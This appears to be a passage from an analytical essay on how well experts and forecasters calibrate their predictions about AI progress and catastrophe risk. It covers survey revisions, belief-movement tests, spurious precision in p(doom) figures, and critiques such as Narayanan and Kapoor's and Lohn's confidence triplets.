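This is the best record in this section, but it was incomplete. Alexander counted 11 of the 32 milestones as achieved, and most of the others could not yet count as misses because their 90% years had not passed. At least one of the researchers' long-range forecasts now looks doubtful. Their median date for AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, was 2051, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The Olympiad is a different competition, but few people who expected the Putnam to take until 2051 would have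 expected Olympiad gold by 2025.

The ranges did much worse in the 2022 survey, when AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers. By 2023 Alexander counted nine milestones as achieved, eight of them before their ranges began. One in nine is a misleading measure of coverage, because only milestones that happened very soon could be counted, so most were bound to be early surprises. It is fairer to compare the eight with all 32 milestones. If the ranges had been well judged, about 10% of the milestones, or three, should have come before their ranges began, but eight already had within about a year of the survey.

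Some of the eight were unusual. Poker programs had already beaten top professionals in 2019, so a researcher who saw poker on the 2022 survey's list of future milestones might reasonably have assumed that she had misunderstood the question. Alexander replies that ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones that had not been achieved when the researchers answered. Their median forecasts for those five were between four and ten years.

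That is a good reply to the suspicion that trick questions confused the researchers. But it also means that a single product launch caused most of the misses. The five milestones were as closely linked as the XPT's four surprises, and an expert who failed to foresee ChatGPT would have missed all five. The 2022 result is strong evidence that these researchers didn't expect language models to improve so quickly, but much weaker evidence that they gave narrow ranges about everything.

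Alexander's grades are also open to argument. He calls the task "hard and subjective". Some milestones, such as winning a poker tournament, are easy to judge, but it is less clear when a program "explains" its moves in a game or answers open-ended questions better than an expert. His table for 2016 lists human-level speech transcription as achieved in 2022 and building 3D models from video as achieved in 2021, but his table for 2022 lists both as unachieved. The 2022 respondents expected both in 2027, so counting them as achieved would raise the number of milestones they predicted too late from nine to 11.

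Translation is another borderline case. Alexander judged in 2023 that AI could not yet translate as well as a fluent amateur. Someone who disagreed would count the 2016 respondents' median date of 2023 as exactly right and the 2022 respondents' median date of 2027 as too late. On speech transcription, more generous grading would make both groups' forecasts look too late.

Alexander checked the researchers' combined range for each milestone, not their individual ranges, so his count cannot be compared directly with AI Digest's 77%. A group's range can be wide even when its members' ranges are narrow, as with the average curve for HLMI. Changes in the researchers' dates between the two surveys are a separate question, since they can be a reasonable response to new evidence.

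### Early results from LEAP

LEAP may eventually provide better evidence than any of these surveys, because the same people keep answering questions with known deadlines. So far its results mostly concern medians. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert predicted in late 2025 that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

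A reader of the report pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts' 14% forecast corresponds to about two problems, so it was too low by about three, and a somewhat easier or harder set could have changed the score by one or two. The experts clearly underestimated progress, but by less than the percentages make it seem.

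The median alone cannot show whether these experts were overprecise. An expert who forecast 14% and gave a 10% chance of 33% or more was surprised but not necessarily too confident, while an expert who gave that outcome a 0.1% chance was too confident. LEAP collects the information needed to distinguish these cases. For example, it asked experts to forecast the value per employee of leading AI companies in 2026. The figure stood at $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less in 2026 and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. Once 2026 is over, anyone can check whether the value fell inside this 50% interval.

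The median expert forecast that METR's measure would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and it is already close to that. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. The record can only go up unless METR revises its measurements, so the final figure will probably be above the median forecast. If it is also above the upper ends of most panelists' ranges, progress will again have been faster than the ranges allowed for, though this miss would hardly be independent of the earlier ones.

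## Do the forecasts move more than their stated uncertainty allows?

It may take decades to learn whether forecasts of human-level AI were right, but forecasters revise them every year or two, and we can examine those revisions now. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2040, then 70% a year later, then 15% the year after that. Each change may have followed real news, but if her forecasts swing this much on every topic, she was too sure of her numbers.

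A rational forecaster cannot expect her credence to rise or fall on average. If she says 20% today but is certain that next year's models will bring her to 30%, she should say 30% now. She may think a rise more likely than a fall, as long as the possible fall is large enough to offset it. For example, an 80% chance of rising from 20% to 22% and a 20% chance of falling to 12% give an average future credence of 0.8 × 22% + 0.2 × 12% = 20%.

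### How much movement is too much

The same principle limits how far her credence should move in total. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned that limit into a test. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Over many forecasts, a rational person's average movement equals the average fall in her uncertainty, so someone who changes her mind a lot should, on average, end up a lot surer.

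One of their examples uses two tosses of a fair coin. An observer starts with 25% credence that both will land heads and moves to 50% if the first does. The table adds a second observer who overreacts and jumps to 70% after one head.

| Tosses | Rational observer | Movement | Overreacting observer | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 | 25%, 70%, 100% | 0.2925 |
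| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 | 25%, 70%, 0% | 0.6925 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Average | | 0.1875 | | 0.2775 |

In the top row, the rational observer's movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and ends at zero, because everyone knows the answer after the second toss. The rational observer's average movement equals that drop of 0.1875. The overreacting observer moves 48% more on average, because after a first head she says 70% when the chance of two heads is only 50%.

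If a forecaster moves from p to q, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). A rational forecaster's q equals p on average, so this expression averages zero. It is positive on average if forecasts above 50% tend to fall later and forecasts below 50% tend to rise, so excess movement means that credences tend to be too extreme.

A single path is weak evidence of a mistake, since a rational observer who sees the coins land heads and then tails moves two-thirds more than the average. In a 2019 version of the article, Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much a single forecaster must move before the path counts as evidence. On a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, a rational forecaster's movement exceeds 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and they suspect the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. Each swing between 30% and 70% adds 0.16, so a forecaster would need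 about 13 swings to exceed 2.07 and nine to exceed 1.31, and few people have changed their minds about AI that often.

The test becomes more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a personal habit. Careless reporting also adds movement, but it could explain the whole 20% only if people who believed 50% reported figures scattered between about 25% and 75%. By contrast, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as they should after the economists removed very rapid fluctuations.

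### Dates need a stated range

Most forecasts of advanced AI are dates, and the test applies to dates only if we also know how uncertain the forecaster was. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be normal for a rational person who thinks extreme outcomes are possible. Her stated variance (the square of the standard deviation) limits how much her expected date should move. If she revises that date until the event happens, her squared revisions should on average add up to the variance she started with.

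Suppose two researchers both expect HLMI in 2060. One gives an 80% interval from 2030 to 2090, which for a bell curve means a variance of about 550 squared years. The other gives 2050 to 2070, a variance of about 61. Both then move their date 13 years earlier, a squared change of 169. That is less than a third of the squared movement the first researcher should expect before HLMI arrives, but almost three times what the second should expect. A rational person with the second researcher's interval would move this much at most about one time in three. One such revision would be only mild evidence that her interval was too narrow, but the evidence would be much stronger if most of a panel with such intervals did the same on unrelated questions.

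Forecast dates also move later simply because HLMI has not arrived. A forecaster who sees a 2% chance of HLMI in every year expects to wait 50 years. After a year without HLMI she still expects to wait 50, so her date is now one year later. This slip was likely from the start, but it doesn't break the rule, because the 98% chance of slipping one year exactly balances the 2% chance that HLMI arrives within the year, 49 years early. If forecasters' dates keep moving earlier while HLMI has not arrived, the forecasters must have learned something unexpected or been wrong to begin with.

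### ESPAI's dates and who gives them

ESPAI's 50% year for HLMI has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and 2042. Portfolio points out that the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. If earlier and later moves were equally likely, all three would be earlier one time in eight, so the direction alone is weak evidence that the early surveys were far wrong. But a researcher who saw the trend in 2023 and expected her own date to keep moving earlier should have moved it earlier immediately.

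By a rough estimate, the later medians stayed within the middle half (25% to 75%) of the earlier curves. According to Grace and colleagues, the 2022 curve reached 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points reaches 25% around 2041, so the 2023 median of 2047 was inside the middle half and the 2024 median of 2042 was only just inside. The 2023 curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The same method puts its 25% point around 2035, so the 2024 median was comfortably inside its middle half. The real curves rise faster in their early years, so they probably reach 25% a little sooner than estimated here.

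This does not show that the ranges were wide enough. They describe when HLMI will arrive, and a forecast made a year later should usually be much closer to the old median than the actual arrival date might be. A 13-year change within about a year is large even for a curve this wide. Part of that width also comes from disagreement between researchers, so many of them could have given individual ranges that a 13-year revision would fall well outside.

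ESPAI cannot show that any individual's forecast moved 13 years, because different people answer each round. The survey median would fall even if no researcher ever changed their forecast, provided newcomers to the field expected HLMI sooner. Grace and colleagues checked one possible cause, the expansion from two conferences to six, and found no notable effect on opinions. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. But AI Impacts weights the two formats equally, and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the format does not explain the change.

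Near-term forecasts moved much less. For the 32 milestones that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. A modest change in expected speed could produce both this small shift and most of the 13-year change for HLMI. A forecaster who decides that progress will be a third faster will expect a task four years away to arrive one year sooner, and HLMI, 40 years away, to arrive ten years sooner. Long-range dates are therefore very sensitive to an assumption about speed that nobody can be sure of, which is a good reason to give wide ranges for them.

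### Following the same people

Metaculus forecasts for general AI have a similar problem to ESPAI's. Anyone can join a question, and some forecasters update often while others leave an old answer in place, so the community median can move even if nobody changes their mind. To test individual forecasters, we would have to follow each account separately.

Forecasters who publish their own dates avoid this problem. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have both published medians and revised them. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at one point, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But each forecaster provides only one series of revisions, and two colleagues who read the same news are not independent tests. Whether a revision is surprising also depends on the range that came with the median. Moving from 2031 to 2035 would be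 unremarkable for someone whose 80% interval had been 2027 to 2050, but surprising if the interval had been 2030 to 2032.

LEAP's standing panel is the best source because its members assign a probability to each outcome. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists divided their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans.

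| Group | Average expected level, summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages moved modestly, and the gap between experts and superforecasters halved, whereas the two groups in the XPT hardly influenced each other in four months. Some individuals changed their answers by much more than the averages moved. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by more than a full level.

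We can roughly compare this movement with the experts' stated uncertainty. In the spring, they gave on average 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels. With the average of 8.06, these figures imply a variance of about 1.3. If each panelist's own distribution looked like that, her squared revisions until 2040 should add up to about 1.3 on average. In the nine months between the surveys, 26% of participants moved by more than one level, so the average squared revision was at least 0.26. That is at least about a fifth of the total expected over more than 14 years.

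That looks like too much, although the calculation is crude. News can arrive in bursts, and these were eventful months for AI. But the average distribution includes disagreement between experts, so a typical panelist's own variance was probably smaller than 1.3, which would make the excess larger. Random error, however, could account for most of the movement. Panelists may have forgotten their old answer or been unsure what "technology of the century" means. If their answers were typically off by a third of a level each time, that alone would add about 0.22 to the average squared revision. Many people also moved sharply down while the average rose, which suggests noise, since shared news should mostly move people in the same direction. If the movement was mostly noise, panelists' answers were more definite than their opinions, which is a form of overprecision.

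The long gap between surveys does not invalidate the comparison. Augenblick and Rabin note that a rational person's beliefs, when observed only occasionally, look like those of someone who receives news in larger batches, and their average movement must still match the fall in uncertainty.

Later date forecasts can also be compared with the spring survey. Its median expert expected AGI by 2050, if it comes before 2100, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same people again and the median falls by 13 years, as ESPAI's did, the new median will be 2037, which is outside that range.

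### Why ESPAI's extinction medians stayed the same

The HLMI date moved 13 years between 2022 and 2023, but ESPAI's two median probabilities of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5% and 10%. In its methodology FAQ, AI Impacts calls it a robust finding that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, because differently worded questions got similar answers.

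A rational person can keep saying 5% for a long time. Her uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so she should expect little movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in her forecast. Suppose she thinks a catastrophe would come without warning. If her forecast drifts from 5% to zero in a hundred equal steps as the danger passes, her total movement is 0.000025. Augenblick and Rabin show that for this reason a single path can never prove that someone moved too little. They suggest using the test only when total movement is at least 3. At 5% per question, that would take about 63 unrelated questions, each followed until it was settled.

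The new dates also did not give every researcher a reason to change her estimate. The main question has no deadline, so a researcher who thinks advanced AI has a 5% chance of ending in disaster whenever it arrives can keep that estimate even if she now expects it sooner. But a researcher who thinks safety depends on how much time people have to prepare should have raised her estimate. Some respondents must hold this view, and the medians don't show that they raised theirs.

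Firm evidence would probably also have brought the answers closer together. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the 2023 question ran from 0% to 70%. With answers this spread out, the median can stay at 5% while many individuals move up and down, as LEAP's panelists did on Silver's scale. The same paper reports that language models' answers to the question averaged 10.2% and did not rise or fall significantly with release date. The models' answers may be steady because their training texts repeat the same figures. Some researchers may likewise repeat a number they have read, perhaps ESPAI's own.

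The steady medians at least suggest that ESPAI drew on similar groups in 2022 and 2023, because the answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a Harvard event, asked a slightly altered version of the main question before the event, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. Their answers show how far a change in the sample can move the result without anyone changing their mind. They are not a correction to the researchers' answers, because the audience had chosen to attend and picked from ranges instead of typing a number.

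The main median doubled in the next survey, so the answers are not completely fixed. But the earlier stability is poor evidence that the estimates were well founded, because the forecast dates moved by more than a decade while the median of a wide spread of answers stayed the same. A person whose answer stays steady can also be overprecise. Augenblick and Rabin show that someone who interprets new evidence in favour of her first impression can change her belief less than she should and still end up too sure.

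## What does a very specific probability of AI catastrophe claim?

The superforecasters in the XPT gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The two decimal places don't show that any of them could tell 0.38% from 0.37% or 0.39%. A median is the middle answer when the answers are ranked, or the average of the middle two when there is an even number of them. If the two middle superforecasters had made rough guesses of one in 400 and one in 200, the median would have been 0.375%, which rounds to 0.38%. The real figure may have arisen differently.

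Summaries and conversions often add digits that nobody chose. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Few people would pick 62%, but a median can fall between common answers such as 60% and 65%. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at about one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports his estimate as 16.7%, although "about one in six" presumably also covers 15% and 18%.

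Individuals mostly answer in round numbers. ESPAI's respondents could type any figure, but every median for extinction or an extremely bad outcome in the first three rounds was exactly 5% or exactly 10%. If the answers had varied smoothly, some of these medians would probably have been 4% or 7%, so many researchers must have typed 5 or 10.

Other forecasters also often give round numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined 888,328 forecasts of political events. Participants could give more exact probabilities, but 49% of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. Clements (2021) found that more than half of the probabilities that American professional forecasters gave for an economic decline in the current quarter were multiples of ten.

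Someone who gives an estimate of 5% is probably not claiming that 4% and 6% are worse estimates. But if her view is closer to 7% and she rounds it, she has to choose between 5% and 10%, which differ by a factor of two.

### What a second digit would mean for one person

Even if a single superforecaster had said 0.38%, the decimals alone would not show that she was overprecise. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 300 would have to round it to 0% in whole percentages, which would mean that extinction by AI is impossible. Like 38%, 0.38% has two significant digits. Its precision depends on how much it differs from neighbouring values in proportion. 0.4% is a third larger than 0.3%, but 0.38% is only about 3% larger than 0.37%.

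A forecaster would have to weigh evidence extremely finely to have a reason for preferring 0.38% to 0.37%. A clue that moved her from 0.37% to 0.38% would be only 1.03 times as likely to appear if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The same clue would move someone at 50% to 50.7%. If we could count comparable cases, we would need about 1.5 million to tell a risk of 0.38% from one of 0.37% with the usual 95% confidence, and about 13,000 to tell 0.4% from 0.3%. Asking people for odds instead of percentages can shift their answers by much more than one step in the second digit.

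We can state a lottery ticket's tiny chance of winning to many digits because we know exactly how the lottery works. Nobody understands the path to an AI catastrophe that well. Even the event can be vague, since two researchers could disagree about which futures count as the "severe disempowerment" in ESPAI's question. This ambiguity alone could change an answer by more than a percentage point.

But a number that isn't round can also be an honest compromise. A forecaster who wavers between 10% and 15%, leaning towards 10%, may say 12%. She cannot really distinguish 12% from 13%, but 12% still describes her view better than 10% or 15% would. So specifying 12% is harmless as long as nobody takes it for a measurement.

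### The case that the numbers have no basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, are the best-known critics of such numbers. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore published probabilities of extinction by AI because no forecaster can justify one to a sceptic.

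An insurer justifies a probability by counting past cases. The estimate of a driver's accident risk may vary by 20% or so with the choice of comparison group, which is precise enough for setting premiums. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

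Asteroid researchers can justify a probability partly from theory. They estimate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. So they can estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has recorded. There is no comparable theory of how AI technology and its governance will develop.

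That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons XPT participants gave for their forecasts and found speculation instead of the quantitative models they had hoped for. Some participants thought AI might take over by persuading the people who run critical systems, while others thought it might look for resources in space and leave humanity alone. Training helps superforecasters use evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little evidence here for training to help.

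Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not show whose small probabilities to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never says less than 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the more accurate forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, which scores people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which averages squared errors, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that a tendency to inflate small risks is "empirically undetectable".

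These huge numbers come mostly from the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. Also, only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and every question had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either scoring rule. Larger exaggerations would be easier to detect. If a forecaster said 1% on 300 unrelated questions and those probabilities were right, the chance that none of the events happened would be about one in 20, so seeing none would be evidence that her probabilities were too high.

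A tournament could ask a thousand unrelated questions about rare events, although that is a lot, but it would not show that skill on those questions carries over to extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the lack of comparable cases therefore still holds, but their point about measuring skill is too strong.

They object to governments restricting what people may do based on a probability estimate that nobody can explain to the people who lose out. They don't claim that one-time events have no probabilities, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful.

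### CSET's confidence triplets

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance, and proposes asking experts for more numbers. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so our confidence that a star will come up should be 1/6. As many as four faces could have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones will say that the probability is 1/3.

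Lohn suggests that experts describe their view with three numbers that add up to one. C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N their certainty that it won't, and I their ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calls C the "Belief" in a catastrophe and 1 − N its "Plausibility". He calculates the probability as C/(C + N), so very different triplets can give the same probability. The table shows two triplets for 25%, a figure from a group of forecasters who worried about AI, and two for the superforecasters' 0.38%. The first two are Lohn's, and the other two are based on his formula.

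| Triplet [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| [0.0038, 0.9962, 0] | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| [0.00038, 0.09962, 0.9] | 0.38% | 0.04% | 90% |

The triplets show how much a person thinks she knows, which a single probability does not. If the expert in the second row raised C from 0.001 to 0.002, her probability would rise from 25% to 40%. The same increase would hardly change the probability of the expert in the first row.

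But a triplet does not determine what probability its author should give. Lohn's formula assumes that what the expert doesn't know resembles what she knows. If we instead gave each hidden face of the die an even chance of having a star, the chance of a star would be 2.5/6, or 42%. Dividing the ignorance evenly in the same way would raise the probability from 25% to about 50% in the table's second row, and from 0.38% to about 45% in the last row. Lohn says in a note that ignorance works like a 50% starting point, which gives different answers from his formula.

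Combining experts' views causes more problems. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule he uses. He acknowledges that the methods can give strange results and that Belief and Plausibility are also "attempts to quantify the unknowable". Experts have less practice with them than with probabilities, so a triplet could easily replace one overprecise number with three. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

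### Replies in defence of a single number

People who defend single probabilities argue that a probability already expresses uncertainty. Someone who says 50% for a coin toss doesn't claim to know how it will land, and someone who says 5% for an AI catastrophe may be admitting that she knows very little. Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning applies to one-time events. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note that Mill and Keynes doubted that it does, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that its similarity to other events depends on how we group them. For example, no country had left the eurozone when people feared that Greece would, but countries had withdrawn from other agreements and changed currency under pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons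 help with politics but think AI is too different from anything before it for them to help there.

A stronger reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. Friedman and colleagues argue that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough to justify the cost. For example, a $10 billion safety rule meant to prevent a $10 trillion disaster pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. A minister who rejects the rule on the grounds that the risk is unknowable has acted as though the reduction were smaller than that.

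Vague words can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. But numbers don't guarantee that people will understand each other. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, a figure that many people would find terrifying.

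A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that uncertainty also counts against their argument. They claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a confident forecast about an unprecedented event. If they are right that we can't tell how large the danger is, governments should choose policies that would also do good if the danger is large.

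To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, and a p(doom) figure doesn't provide that. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without considering how people might respond, but AI risk exists only because of what people do, and companies try to make their systems controllable even when no policy requires it. One person's 5% may assume strict regulation while another's assumes none, and the two could agree about everything else. It would be more useful to estimate the chance of catastrophe both with and without a given rule.

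For many decisions the second digit hardly matters. If the safety rule in the example would halve the risk, it would be worth its cost at any risk above 0.2%, so the decision would be the same at 0.38%, 0.5% or 3%. A risk of one in a million would change the decision.

### What rounding cost good forecasters

If fine distinctions between probabilities are meaningless, rounding should not make forecasts worse. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first identified superforecasters. They used forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

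They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal categories, replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category, and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three categories, for instance, both 70% and 99% became 83.3%. They averaged the scores by question. The table shows the average percentage by which rounding increased the error.

| Group | Seven categories | Three | Two |
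|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters lost far more from rounding because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.0001. Rounding 1% to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven categories, makes that error about 50 times larger, though still tiny. A few such questions can account for most of the average loss. The superforecasters' median loss was smaller than their average loss but still substantial, at 10.2% with seven categories and 54.7% with three.

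A considerable strength of the study by Friedman and colleagues is that they rounded the forecasts themselves, so they could compare the same judgment with and without its detail. Clements also found that economists who round more tend to be less accurate, but he points out that this may only be because poor forecasters round more.

For unlikely events, the effect of rounding depended on who was forecasting. When superforecasters gave a probability below about 14%, rounding it to 7.1% raised their error by 86% on average and by 32% at the median. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these low probabilities raised the average error by 3.4% but slightly lowered the median error. Under the logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, rounding improved the median score by 7.5%. Nearly a fifth of all the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, so many ordinary forecasters were probably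 too certain, and rounding made their forecasts less extreme.

This is good evidence that skilled people can tell 1% from 7% on political questions, but not that they can tell 0.38% from 0.5%, because the test would have rounded both to 7.1%. The average superforecaster could use about 11 categories, each about nine points wide, before finer ones stopped producing a detectable gain. The researchers chose a cautious method that probably understates this ability, but nine points is still far coarser than a hundredth of a point. They also didn't test long-range forecasts. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed.

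### What a range on a probability could mean

A superforecaster might say "between 0.1% and 1%" instead of 0.38%. People disagree about whether such a range means anything, because no later observation will show that the chance of extinction was 0.4%. In a note, Friedman and colleagues write that a single number is the right way to express uncertainty about a probability, though not about a quantity. Saying that a probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 45% and 55% conveys the same expectation as saying 50%.

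Someone might think the risk depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% if it is easy, 5% if it is moderately hard, and 30% if it is very hard. She thinks the three cases are equally likely, so her overall probability is (1% + 5% + 30%)/3 = 12%. The plain average is right because, in 300 possible worlds with 100 of each kind, one easy world, five moderate ones and 30 very hard ones would end in catastrophe on average, which is 36 out of 300, or 12%.

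She should pay up to 12 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if catastrophe occurs. Someone drawing a ball from an urn with 12 black balls and 88 white ones should pay the same for a ticket that pays a dollar if the ball is black, so the range makes no difference to a single bet.

The range does show how far new evidence could move her. Suppose researchers publish a result that is three times as likely if safety is very hard as in either of the other cases. The three cases now have weights of 1, 1 and 3, and her credence rises to (1% + 5% + 3 × 30%)/5 = 19.2%. A result that is three times as likely in either of the other cases as in the very hard case would lower it to 6.9%. If she found out which case was true, her credence would become 1%, 5% or 30%. The person with the urn already knows its contents, so no research would change that person's 12%.

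By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, her credence of 12% has an uncertainty of 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106. Learning which case is true would remove about 0.016 of this on average, or roughly a sixth. The rest would remain until the catastrophe happened or the danger passed. This matters when a government must decide whether to act now or pay for research first, because research could remove only about that sixth.

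A range becomes testable if it describes a person's own future answers. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 12% and is 80% sure that her answer two years from now will be between 5% and 25%. We will be able to observe that answer, so this is an ordinary subjective interval, and with many of them we can calculate coverage, the share that contain the later answer. The Forecasting Research Institute could ask LEAP's panelists for such intervals.

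The example also shows how two people with the same beliefs can give different numbers. Our forecaster's average is 12%, but her median, the middle of her three values, is 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that standard scoring rules reward people for reporting the average, while the median may be closer to what we intuitively mean by someone's belief. Two researchers who report 5% and 12% may therefore disagree only about how to summarise their doubts, although 12% is the correct price for the bet.

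### Precision built by multiplication

Some forecasters arrive at a specific number by splitting the catastrophe into steps. The best-known example is philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming the earlier steps had occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, at an affordable cost | 65% |
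| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe systems than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%. His method usefully lets a critic who thinks the total is wrong say which step she disputes. But all six inputs are multiples of 5%, and small changes to them compound. Raising each by five percentage points would have given 8.4%, and lowering each by five would have given 3.0%.

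Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%. Modest changes to individual steps could have doubled the total, for example raising 40% to 46%, 65% to 75% and 80% to 92% wherever they occur in the table. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, found no published account of which steps Carlsmith had changed, so nobody can tell whether he learned something about a particular step or adjusted the total directly because it felt too low.

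Modest disagreements about probabilities can become enormous when the probabilities are multiplied. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 estimates of various dangers in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They describe two sets of researchers who estimated the chance that risky influenza experiments would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

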